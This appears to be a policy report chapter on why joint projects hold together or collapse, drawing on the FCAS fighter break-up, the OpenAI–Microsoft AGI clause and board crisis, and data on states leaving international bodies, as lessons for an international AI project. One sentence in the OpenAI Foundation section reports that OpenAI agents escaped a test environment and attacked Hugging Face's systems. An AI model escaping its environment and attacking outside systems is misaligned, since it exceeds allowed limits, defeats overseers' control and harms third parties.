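Researchers and politicians have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN-like laboratory that would do open AI research for the public good. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared Europe's planned AI computing centres to CERN. How closely such a project matched CERN's stability would depend on what it produced.

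| | A laboratory for open safety research | A project to build the most capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Results | It could publish most of them | It would have to keep the weights secret |
| Military value | Limited for much of the work | High |
| What a departing member takes | Little that other countries lack | Know-how, and perhaps a copy of the weights |
| Effect of an exit on the others | They lose money and staff | They may gain a competitor |
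| One vote per state | Large members might accept it | The leading state would probably refuse |

A safety laboratory could study how to test models, detect deception or work out what happens inside a trained network. Members could leave and return, as Spain did at CERN. The comparison with CERN is imperfect, though, because some safety research also helps developers make more capable systems, and a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model can help someone who wants to use them. CERN also owns the machines its scientists use, whereas a safety laboratory would probably have to ask companies for access to frontier models, and the companies or their governments could withdraw it.

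A project at the frontier would lack most of what made CERN stable, and it could not simply adopt the space station's safeguard instead. A partner that left the space station would not have a working station of its own, but a partner that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would still have the complete model. The project proposed for mid-sized powers would face the same problem on a smaller scale if its models came close to the frontier.

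A laboratory might also begin with safety research and gradually move into building frontier models, because researchers need capable models to study. At CERN, two thirds of the members can approve a new accelerator, but changing the convention's ban on military work would require every member's consent. The founders of a CERN for AI could protect its purpose in the same way, by writing a limit on the size of its models into the charter. Any member could then veto a higher limit, but another member could still train a larger model elsewhere.

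## The Franco-German fighter aircraft that was abandoned in 2026

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to replace their fighters from about 2040. After nine years they had not flown even a demonstrator, and in June 2026 the French and German leaders gave up on building the aircraft together. It was hard to hold to a compromise because France, unlike CERN's members, who cannot do the next experiment alone, could build its next fighter without its partners.

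President Macron and Chancellor Merkel announced the fighter project in July 2017. It would combine a piloted fighter with drones and a "combat cloud" network linking aircraft, sensors and weapons. The French senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020), in *Rapport d'information n° 642 (2019-2020)*, called it primarily a Franco-German political project. It was also half of a bargain in which France would lead on the fighter and Germany on a new tank, according to DW's *Why are Europe's biggest defense projects in trouble?* (2026). Spain joined the fighter project in 2019.

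### Three governments and two companies

The governments set the requirements, paid the bills and approved each phase. They divided the work into seven areas, such as the aircraft, the engine and the combat cloud, and named a lead company and a main partner for each. Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, led on the aircraft. Airbus represented German and Spanish industry there, and led on the drones. (France was on both sides of the table, since it owns about a tenth of Airbus, as Germany does.)

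The project's principles for choosing leaders and dividing work conflicted from the start. Under the "best athlete" rule, the company with proven skill in an area was supposed to lead it. But the three countries also wanted equal shares of the work on the aircraft, so Airbus, acting for two of them, had two thirds and Dassault, which led the work, had one third.

The published cost estimates are unofficial. In 2020 the two senators cited analysts who expected the system to cost €50 billion to €80 billion, depending largely on whether the fighter would have a pilot (Tran, 2020, *FCAS Odyssey*). By 2026 the usual estimate was €80 billion to €100 billion (Müller and Issel, *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*). These figures cover the whole system, so the aircraft alone would have cost less.

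Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret warned in 2020 that the first two contracts, worth €220 million together, were too small to prevent any partner from turning back. They wanted a single agreement to fund the work until a demonstrator flew, to make the programme "irreversible". The governments kept approving one phase at a time. Even after a contract of about €3.2 billion in 2022, they had committed only around 4% of the programme's likely total cost, so leaving was still cheap. Paying in stages also saved them from spending far more on an aircraft they could not agree on.

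### What they disagreed about

The companies' most public quarrel was over leadership. Dassault argued that it knew how to develop a combat aircraft "from A to Z", and that the company responsible for the result had to be able to make the decisions. It had a good case, since the senators counted France as one of only three countries able to build an entire combat aircraft, with the United States and Russia. According to a French senator cited in Meier's *Dassault criticizes Airbus over technical delays in FCAS project, says French senator*, Dassault also complained that Airbus's German arm could not deliver some technical components. Airbus replied that such a large project needed a more balanced partnership. It represented two of the three governments that were paying, and those two had not joined to finance a French aircraft.

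The companies also had to decide how to share the knowledge each already had and the knowledge the project would produce. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents because Airbus might use them to become a competitor. Airbus's best argument was that the aircraft would probably fly until 2080, so if Germany and Spain could not understand its design well enough to modify it, they would depend on a French company for forty years.

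Both fears were reasonable. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported that, three days after the break-up became public, Airbus and seven other companies planned to sign an agreement to build their own fighter. The more Dassault taught its partners, the less they would need it, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes.

Dividing the work equally helped each government justify the cost at home, but it meant giving difficult jobs to less experienced companies. Dassault could point to the A400M, a European military transport aircraft that was years late, and the senators recommended the "best athlete" rule to avoid repeating its mistakes. They also argued that manufacturers keep their most advanced skills only by working on real programmes, and would find it very hard to skip a generation of aircraft. They were thinking mainly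 of French companies, but the argument applies equally to Germany, which would be even less able to build the next fighter if its engineers did only minor work on this one.

The governments wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry its nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. A carrier limits how large and heavy a fighter can be, but the French navy still expected this one to weigh about 30 tonnes, compared with 24 for a fully loaded Rafale. Germany has no carrier. In 2020 the senators still expected the aircraft to carry the American nuclear bombs that Germany is assigned under NATO arrangements. Germany then chose the American F-35 for that job, so only France still needed the new aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

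By 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz was openly asking whether Germany needed a new piloted fighter. Airbus offered to develop two versions, one for each set of needs. This would have solved the military problem but lost much of the saving from sharing. The offer also seems to have worsened relations between the companies.

### A year of failed mediation

In 2022 the project could move to its second stage only after the countries' leaders intervened over work shares and access to existing technology, according to RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis from a British defence institute. The companies were supposed to bid for the next phase in 2025, but neither did.

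Officials and ministers failed to settle the dispute that summer and autumn. The governments promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one. They tried again to settle it in February, March and April 2026, and in April Trappier stopped negotiating with Airbus over the aircraft. Macron and Merz discussed the deadlock in early June at a summit in Montenegro and concluded that they could not break it. German officials made the decision public on 8 June (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

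The original bargain had also weakened. Germany had accepted French leadership on the fighter partly to protect its tank industry, but by 2026 that industry was growing faster than it had in decades and no longer needed protection. Germany also had a much larger defence budget. Bavaria, where most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is based, had strong influence in Merz's government through the CSU, the state's governing party. RUSI judged that Macron was politically weak and had little influence over Dassault.

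### Why Dassault could refuse

Suppose a joint aircraft costs 90, and three countries split the cost and the work equally. France could build a simpler one alone for 60.

| | Joint aircraft | French aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| French government pays | 30 | 60 |
| French companies receive in work | 30 | 60 |

The French government loses 30 from a break-up, so it should be willing to give up quite a lot to avoid one. But a break-up also brings French companies twice as much work. Dassault could therefore refuse a compromise that would have been good for France, as long as it expected the government to pay for a national aircraft. That expectation was reasonable, because France's nuclear force relies partly on aircraft and Dassault is the only French company that builds fighters. Dassault could also keep selling the Rafale while it waited.

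Lack of money weakened Dassault's position. Trappier told the French Senate in July 2026 that Dassault had the skills to build the next fighter but couldn't pay for it alone, according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*. Germany had more money, but since 1945 it had never developed a fighter and its engine outside a multinational programme. A deal should therefore have been valuable to both countries, but it wasn't easy to reach because Dassault could immediately use its skills to improve the Rafale, while Germany needed another partner before it could spend its money on a new fighter.

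### France had left before

Trappier reminded the senators that France had built a fighter by itself after leaving the Eurofighter project, according to Air Data News' *Dassault leaves door open to new fighter partners after FCAS collapse*. In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain had tried to agree on a common aircraft. France wanted a lighter one that could fly from aircraft carriers, and wanted Dassault to lead the design. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France, and Spain soon joined them.

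France had a real alternative before the split. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986 and led to the Rafale.

The other four divided the work on the Eurofighter according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. Britain and Germany began with 33% each, Italy with 21% and Spain with 13%. When Germany later cut its order, its share of the work fell too. Each country got its own assembly line, which was expensive but helped to keep all four in the project. Germany tried to leave in 1992 to save money, but stayed once its partners agreed to a cheaper version. The German air force received its first Eurofighters in 2004, and the French air force has flown the Rafale since 2006, so neither project was much faster.

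The Eurofighter survived France's departure because Britain could design both a fighter and its engine. In 2026, Germany and Spain had no partner with that experience to replace France. A joint project's survival after losing its strongest member depends heavily on whether the others can do that member's work.

### What each country did next

Two days after the announcement, France's armed forces minister said the country could build its next fighter by 2040, according to Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?* (2026). *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026) reports that France's procurement agency placed the first contracts for the Rafale F5, an upgraded version of the Rafale, in September. Dassault expects this "Super Rafale" between 2033 and 2035. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) reports that France plans to begin the prototype phase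 for the entirely new aircraft in 2027 and full development in 2029. Trappier would accept a partner from outside Europe, provided France leads.

Germany has not decided how to replace the abandoned fighter. Merz said in June that German industry had the necessary expertise, but in November his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said it could not manage such a project alone. Pistorius expects to choose between two options by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026). Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter, or Airbus could develop one with other European partners for the early 2040s.

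Britain invited Germany to join GCAP in October. Two weeks later, a leaked paper showed that German defence officials preferred to work with Sweden and Spain, whose needs they considered similar. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, notes that someone may have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position, and that there is no guarantee Airbus would get on better with Saab, the Swedish fighter maker, than it did with Dassault. Joining GCAP would save years of work, but Britain, Italy and Japan have already divided up most of the important jobs. German officials have warned of a subordinate role, and employee representatives at an Airbus site in Bavaria oppose joining, as Satam (2026) reported on 30 November in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*. Germany may therefore have to accept the kind of junior position with Britain that Airbus refused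 with Dassault.

Spain's direction is less clear. A group of Spanish companies has joined the Airbus-led effort (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*).

France and Germany agreed to continue with the combat cloud, possibly under the old FCAS name so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. Trappier dismissed the cloud as "water vapour" and doubted it would survive Germany's wish for its own satellites. The quarrel has spread to the Eurodrone, a separate surveillance aircraft. Trappier says Airbus tried to remove Dassault from that project. Before the collapse, RUSI predicted that a split over the fighter would probably lead to others.

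### Governments or companies?

Macron's office said the German government had concluded that it could not put more pressure on the companies. *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that Franziska Brantner, a leader of Germany's Greens, thought politicians should have forced the project through. Both accounts treat the companies as the obstacle, and the missing bids support this. Neither company had a vote alongside the three governments, but either could stop the project by refusing to bid.

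But the governments had given the companies that power. Each government relied on one national company for its fighters and had nobody else to hire. They could have changed the work shares, paid one side to accept a smaller role, or bought the technology rights themselves. Each option meant spending money or losing jobs at home, which no government wanted. The governments also disagreed over carriers and nuclear weapons, but they had known this for years and it had not stopped them before 2025. The companies' refusal probably decided when the project ended, and the governments' differences made it less worth saving.

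A state-run AI project would face a similar risk if it hired a company to develop the system, as MacAskill proposes. Few companies can train a frontier system, so the members might have no replacement if their contractor refused to start the next training run or share its methods. Hiring two companies would give them an alternative, but the companies might fight over leadership and secrets as Dassault and Airbus did, especially if each had its own government's support. An AI company might also find it easier to leave than Dassault did, because it can sell its next model to private customers, while Dassault needs a government to pay for a new fighter.

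The members would have the most bargaining power before they signed the first contract. They could require the contractor to document its training methods well enough for another company to take over, and agree with it in advance on a price for those methods. The best companies might refuse such terms, in which case the members would learn before building anything how much they depended on those companies.

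## OpenAI and Microsoft: how control terms changed as the technology advanced

OpenAI and Microsoft have been partners since 2019, and their contracts are probably the best evidence from frontier AI of what happens to an agreement on control as the technology advances. The comparison with a project run by states is loose because the partners are companies and a nonprofit, they never had equal joint control, and American courts could enforce their contracts. But for several years their agreement contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The satellite and fighter projects had no equivalent clause.

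### Who held what

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. According to GeekWire, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $12 billion in later rounds. It also supplied the computers and received a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

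The licence covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Besides dividing profits, the clause therefore left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell AGI, if it ever had it.

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost the same words OpenAI had used in its charter a year earlier. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

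*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that under later terms, from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was more concrete, but applying it still required a forecast, because a system might be able to earn $100 billion years before it did.

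In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would make the final decision by verifying the declaration. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but would no longer end its licence. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The same deadline would apply to models that OpenAI kept for research or internal use.

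On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they replaced the terms two months later. According to Microsoft (2026), the licence still runs through 2032 under the April agreement but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

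| Terms | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What AGI would do to Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Its licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI, subject to a test of about $100 billion in potential profits | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | It would lose exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods, but keep its licence to models and products |
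| April 2026 | Nobody needs to decide for the licence or the payments | Its licence to models and products and its revenue payments would continue |

Willison and several news outlets concluded that the clause no longer applied. Part of it may still apply, because the April announcement did not mention the rights to research methods, which had also depended on the panel.

### Why the trigger was hard to live with

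People could easily disagree in good faith about whether a system met the original definition of AGI. If a system outperformed people at most office work but could not mend a pipe or nurse a patient, the answer would depend on whether physical work counted and whether "most" referred to tasks, jobs or wages. Proposed AI treaties with terms triggered by a system's capabilities face the same difficulty.

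The partners also had opposite interests in when AGI was declared, since an early declaration would free OpenAI from its largest obligations, while a late one would let Microsoft keep selling the technology. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a strong model as a pretext to declare AGI prematurely (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). OpenAI had a commitment problem because it could not credibly promise not to invoke the clause as its models became more valuable.

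That uncertainty could discourage investment. Suppose Microsoft could spend 10 to build a product on OpenAI's models and earn 3 a year from it for five years, for a profit of 5. If OpenAI ended the licence after two years, Microsoft would lose 4. It should therefore not build the product if it thinks the chance of that is above about 56%, even though the product would be worth building under a secure licence.

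The clause was also awkward for OpenAI, because declaring AGI would have meant breaking with the company that supplied its computers and probably fighting a long court case over the definition. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement in 2025 to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on the change, and Nolan describes the negotiations with Microsoft, which took nearly a year, as the main obstacle. Threatening to declare AGI was useful in those talks, but OpenAI could gain more by giving up the clause in exchange for Microsoft's agreement than by using it.

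An expert panel removed the risk that one party would judge its own case. It did not make the definition clearer, and the October announcement did not explain who would choose the experts. Both companies would still have faced a single decision by outside experts that could move billions of dollars, and fixed dates were easier to plan around.

### What each company got

In October 2025 OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the restructuring and the freedom to buy computing power without offering the business to Microsoft first. Microsoft got a stake of about 27%, then worth some $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power, though the limit was far above what leading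 models used at the time.

OpenAI's plans with Amazon were the immediate reason for the April changes. OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft was concerned that these plans would breach its contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft took no legal action. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves.

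OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in return for giving up exclusivity, no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's models. That share had been 20%. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, up to a cap that is unspecified, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

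The outside-options model explains this second round fairly well. OpenAI had found another large supplier before it won better terms, and Microsoft had begun offering Anthropic's models in its office software. Neither company needed the other as much as before, but a complete break would still have been expensive. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total, in the quarter that ended in September 2026.

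The renegotiation seems to have worked for both companies. They changed the terms twice in six months without going to court, and each kept some protection against the other. Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models even if OpenAI comes to prefer Amazon, and OpenAI can work with other companies if Microsoft treats it badly. They also reached these terms before anyone had declared AGI, which probably made it easier to agree, but nobody knows whether Microsoft would have accepted a declaration under the old terms.

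The nonprofit fared worse. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and former staff, had campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the end of nonprofit control over AGI "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created its commercial arm only to finance that goal. Microsoft and OpenAI resolved a commercial dispute partly by dropping a restriction that was supposed to protect the public. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She won several safety conditions in 2025, but they did not include keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence.

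### Altman's dismissal and return

The nonprofit's board had used its strongest formal power two years earlier. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the following Tuesday night, the four had agreed to take Altman back.

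Their reasons became clearer in later testimony. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says he thought dismissal was the right response. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". Toner told the court that the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single issue, as Fortune (2026) reports. McCauley said other people in the company had started to copy Altman's lying, according to Lopatto's reports from the trial. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman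 Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Nadella was unconvinced. He testified that he could not get a straight answer from the directors, suspected jealousy or poor communication, and considered the affair "amateur city", according to California Insider. Sutskever has since criticised the process too, saying the board rushed because it was inexperienced. Much of his evidence had come from Murati, and he had not checked it with the other people involved. He later realised that he had only second-hand knowledge of one of his accusations, which concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review.

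An independent review found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The law firm that conducted the review also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. No court or regulator overruled the board.

Brockman resigned in protest at Altman's firing, and Nadella feared that staff would leave in large numbers. He offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft, partly to keep them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft was also ready to hire the rest of the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was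 trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

At a meeting that week, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her argument had some logic, since a nonprofit founded to make AI safe might prefer no company to a dangerous one. But letting OpenAI collapse could not have stopped the work. Microsoft had a licence to the models and the computers to run them, and it was about to hire OpenAI's staff. The project would probably have moved to a company the directors did not control.

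Microsoft then influenced the choice of their successors. Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates in a text thread shortly before OpenAI announced his return and a new board, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. GeekWire reports that court documents show which candidates the executives vetoed, endorsed or suggested. Microsoft had no right to choose any director, but its objections counted because OpenAI badly needed its cooperation.

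It is hard to tell how much of this was inevitable. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, lined up a successor whom staff trusted, and spoken to Microsoft in advance, some employees might have taken their side. But many employees owned shares whose value depended on Altman's plans, so even a good explanation might not have won them over.

### What the foundation can decide now

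The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the 2025 restructuring with 26% of the company and several powers that do not depend on that stake. It holds special Class N shares that give it control of the company's board. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell the rest of its stake and keep that control. The main terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

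| Decision | What the foundation can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | Appoint all of the company's directors, and remove them | Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year |
| Whether to release a model | Stop the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | The chief executive makes the first decision, and the foundation has few people to check it |
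| Whether to sell the company or change its mission | Refuse consent | It must tell California 21 days before agreeing |
| Whether to train a model or use it internally | Demand safety measures, or replace the directors | The memorandum names no power to stop either |

Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director. If votes followed the stakes announced in October 2025, removing one against the foundation's wishes would have required Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders together held only about 47%. The foundation would still choose the replacement. OpenAI has raised more money since then, so the current percentages will differ.

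The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power over releases. On safety matters, its members must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain considers this the biggest improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company. The group doubts that part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without their own staff, and notes that OpenAI has not published the document defining the committee's role.

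The committee's explicit power to halt a release also applies late in a model's development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A decision about public release could not have prevented this attack.

By October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board without voting, the OpenAI Foundation announced. Two finance executives who became directors in July serve on both boards.

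The nine directors with two roles would have to use the foundation's powers against a company they also run. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and rights to shares in the company were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

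The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its authority in 2023 but failed. The safety committee is not publicly known to have halted a release since then.

Another attempt to remove the chief executive could fail for the same reasons as the last one. Staff can still leave, and Microsoft still has a licence to the models and is now free to build AGI itself. Delaying a single model would probably be easier, because it would not force employees to choose between the board and the chief executive. It would be harder if the company needed that model to keep up with its competitors.

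## How often international bodies and joint ventures lose members or end

States seldom leave international organisations, but firms often end joint ventures, which are companies that two or more firms own together. Many of these ventures end because one partner buys out the other. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often partners leave, because historians tend to write about partnerships that collapsed in public or lasted unusually long. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by counting every exit and closure they could find, and business researchers have done similar work on joint ventures.

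### States that leave

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) give the broadest count of departures in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* They searched mainly news reports for exits since 1914 from 534 organisations, each with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits. In about a fifth of these, the other members had suspended a state, and the remaining 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide.

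States threaten to leave international bodies much more often than they leave. By some calculations, they carry out only about one threat in ten, and about half of the states that withdraw later return. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Russia's announcements that it would leave the space station also look more typical now than they did at the time.

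States that leave have often moved away from the other members' policies and are often losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain the second pattern by bargaining. A declining state's threat to leave is most effective now, while a rising state can wait and negotiate from a stronger position. This may still fit the outside-options model, in which the partner whose alternatives improve leaves. Most of these organisations don't teach their members a valuable technology, so a state can grow stronger without becoming better able to replace what the organisation does. In a joint AI project, a partner that was falling behind might threaten to leave early, while the others still needed its money or machines.

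Most exits do not lead to others, though a powerful state's departure can. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had followed by 2017. An earlier paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), casts doubt on whether withdrawals generally end organisations. The risk of an organisation ending does rise when founding members leave.

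News reports probably miss quiet departures from obscure bodies and threats that diplomats made in private. The count of withdrawals also stops in 2022, so the finding that they are not becoming more common may not hold for the years since. In January 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS, which had suspended them after military coups. A year later the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies.

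The American list includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, and some of the bodies on it don't have states as members. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and on 31 December 2026 it will leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time. But it is staying in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, and in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council. That is mildly encouraging for a project that would give it 52% of the votes, though it is little evidence that the United States would stay if the other members could outvote it.

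### Organisations that die, and some that barely live

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39%) had died, meaning that their members had closed or replaced them or that they had been inactive for more than ten years.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor took over some or all of its work | 61 |
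| The members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded into inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or joined one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Nearly half of the organisations that ended had a successor or merged with another body, so their members went on cooperating in some form. The other 110, about a fifth of all 561, dissolved, expired or gradually became inactive. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but a new one will probably last longer, because that average leaves out the 343 that were still operating.

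Technical and scientific bodies and organisations with many members were less likely to die than most. Security organisations had the highest death rate if replacement and merger count as survival. For example, of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, the year the First World War began, 16 had died by 1929, including both security organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors had twice as many members on average. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that size may partly be a result of success, since organisations that work well attract members. Still, a frontier AI project with nine founders, restricted membership and military uses would have several features associated with early death, more than a large, open laboratory for safety research would have.

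Her study omits arrangements between only two states, such as British and American control of the Thor missiles. It also doesn't compare voting rules, because procedures from different centuries are hard to measure on one scale, so it can't show whether vetoes help an organisation last or make it more likely to fail.

An international body can also survive while barely functioning. A European body for standardising railways formally outlived the First World War and gained members, but rivalry between France and Germany practically deadlocked it from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

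In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she compared the members' actual trade with what a standard economic model would predict from their size, distance, language and colonial ties. She classed an organisation as a "zombie" if it kept meeting but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% of the organisations were alive and functioning, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

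Trade is a rough measure of how well an organisation works, because war or bad roads can also reduce it. ECOWAS achieved little in trade but built what many considered Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a later policy brief, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

Gray thinks organisations stay active mainly when they can attract good staff and let them carry out policy without constant interference. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts partly because its headquarters were in Georgetown, Guyana, where crime had become severe. A government AI project would find hiring even harder, since it would compete for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world. It might keep all its members and their vetoes while other developers built more advanced systems.

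### The right to leave, and how long it takes

Most treaties let members withdraw. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found a withdrawal clause in 70% of a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. About 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state set aside some obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

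An exit clause can make it easier for weak states to join. When the founders of the International Monetary Fund gave rich countries more votes, they also let every member withdraw, so that small countries could leave if the large ones treated them badly. An adviser to the US State Department thought this would act "as a brake" on the large countries, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where a majority could outvote a member than where decisions had to be unanimous. MacAskill's draft treaty is unusual because it would give the United States a majority but give the smaller founders no right to withdraw. The smaller founders might reasonably ask for an exit clause before signing.

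If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave. A state that can overcome this presumption must still give at least twelve months' notice. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) writes that he knows of no international agreement that expressly forbids withdrawal, and that a state may cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect. The Convention covers only treaties between states, so a company's right to leave a joint AI project would depend on its contract.

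Twelve months' notice is only a default, and more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample set some other period, according to Huysmans and Crombez's *Exit Clauses* (2016). The four months that Finke recommends for an AI agreement would be short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), Koremenos and Nau argue that long notice periods discourage sudden, opportunistic exits. The other members have time to respond, so the departing state gains less from surprise. Some treaties also have a waiting period during which no member may give notice. Urenco's partners agreed to wait ten years. The Paris climate agreement had a three-year wait followed by a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States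 would leave, but it did not do so until November 2020, and it rejoined 107 days later.

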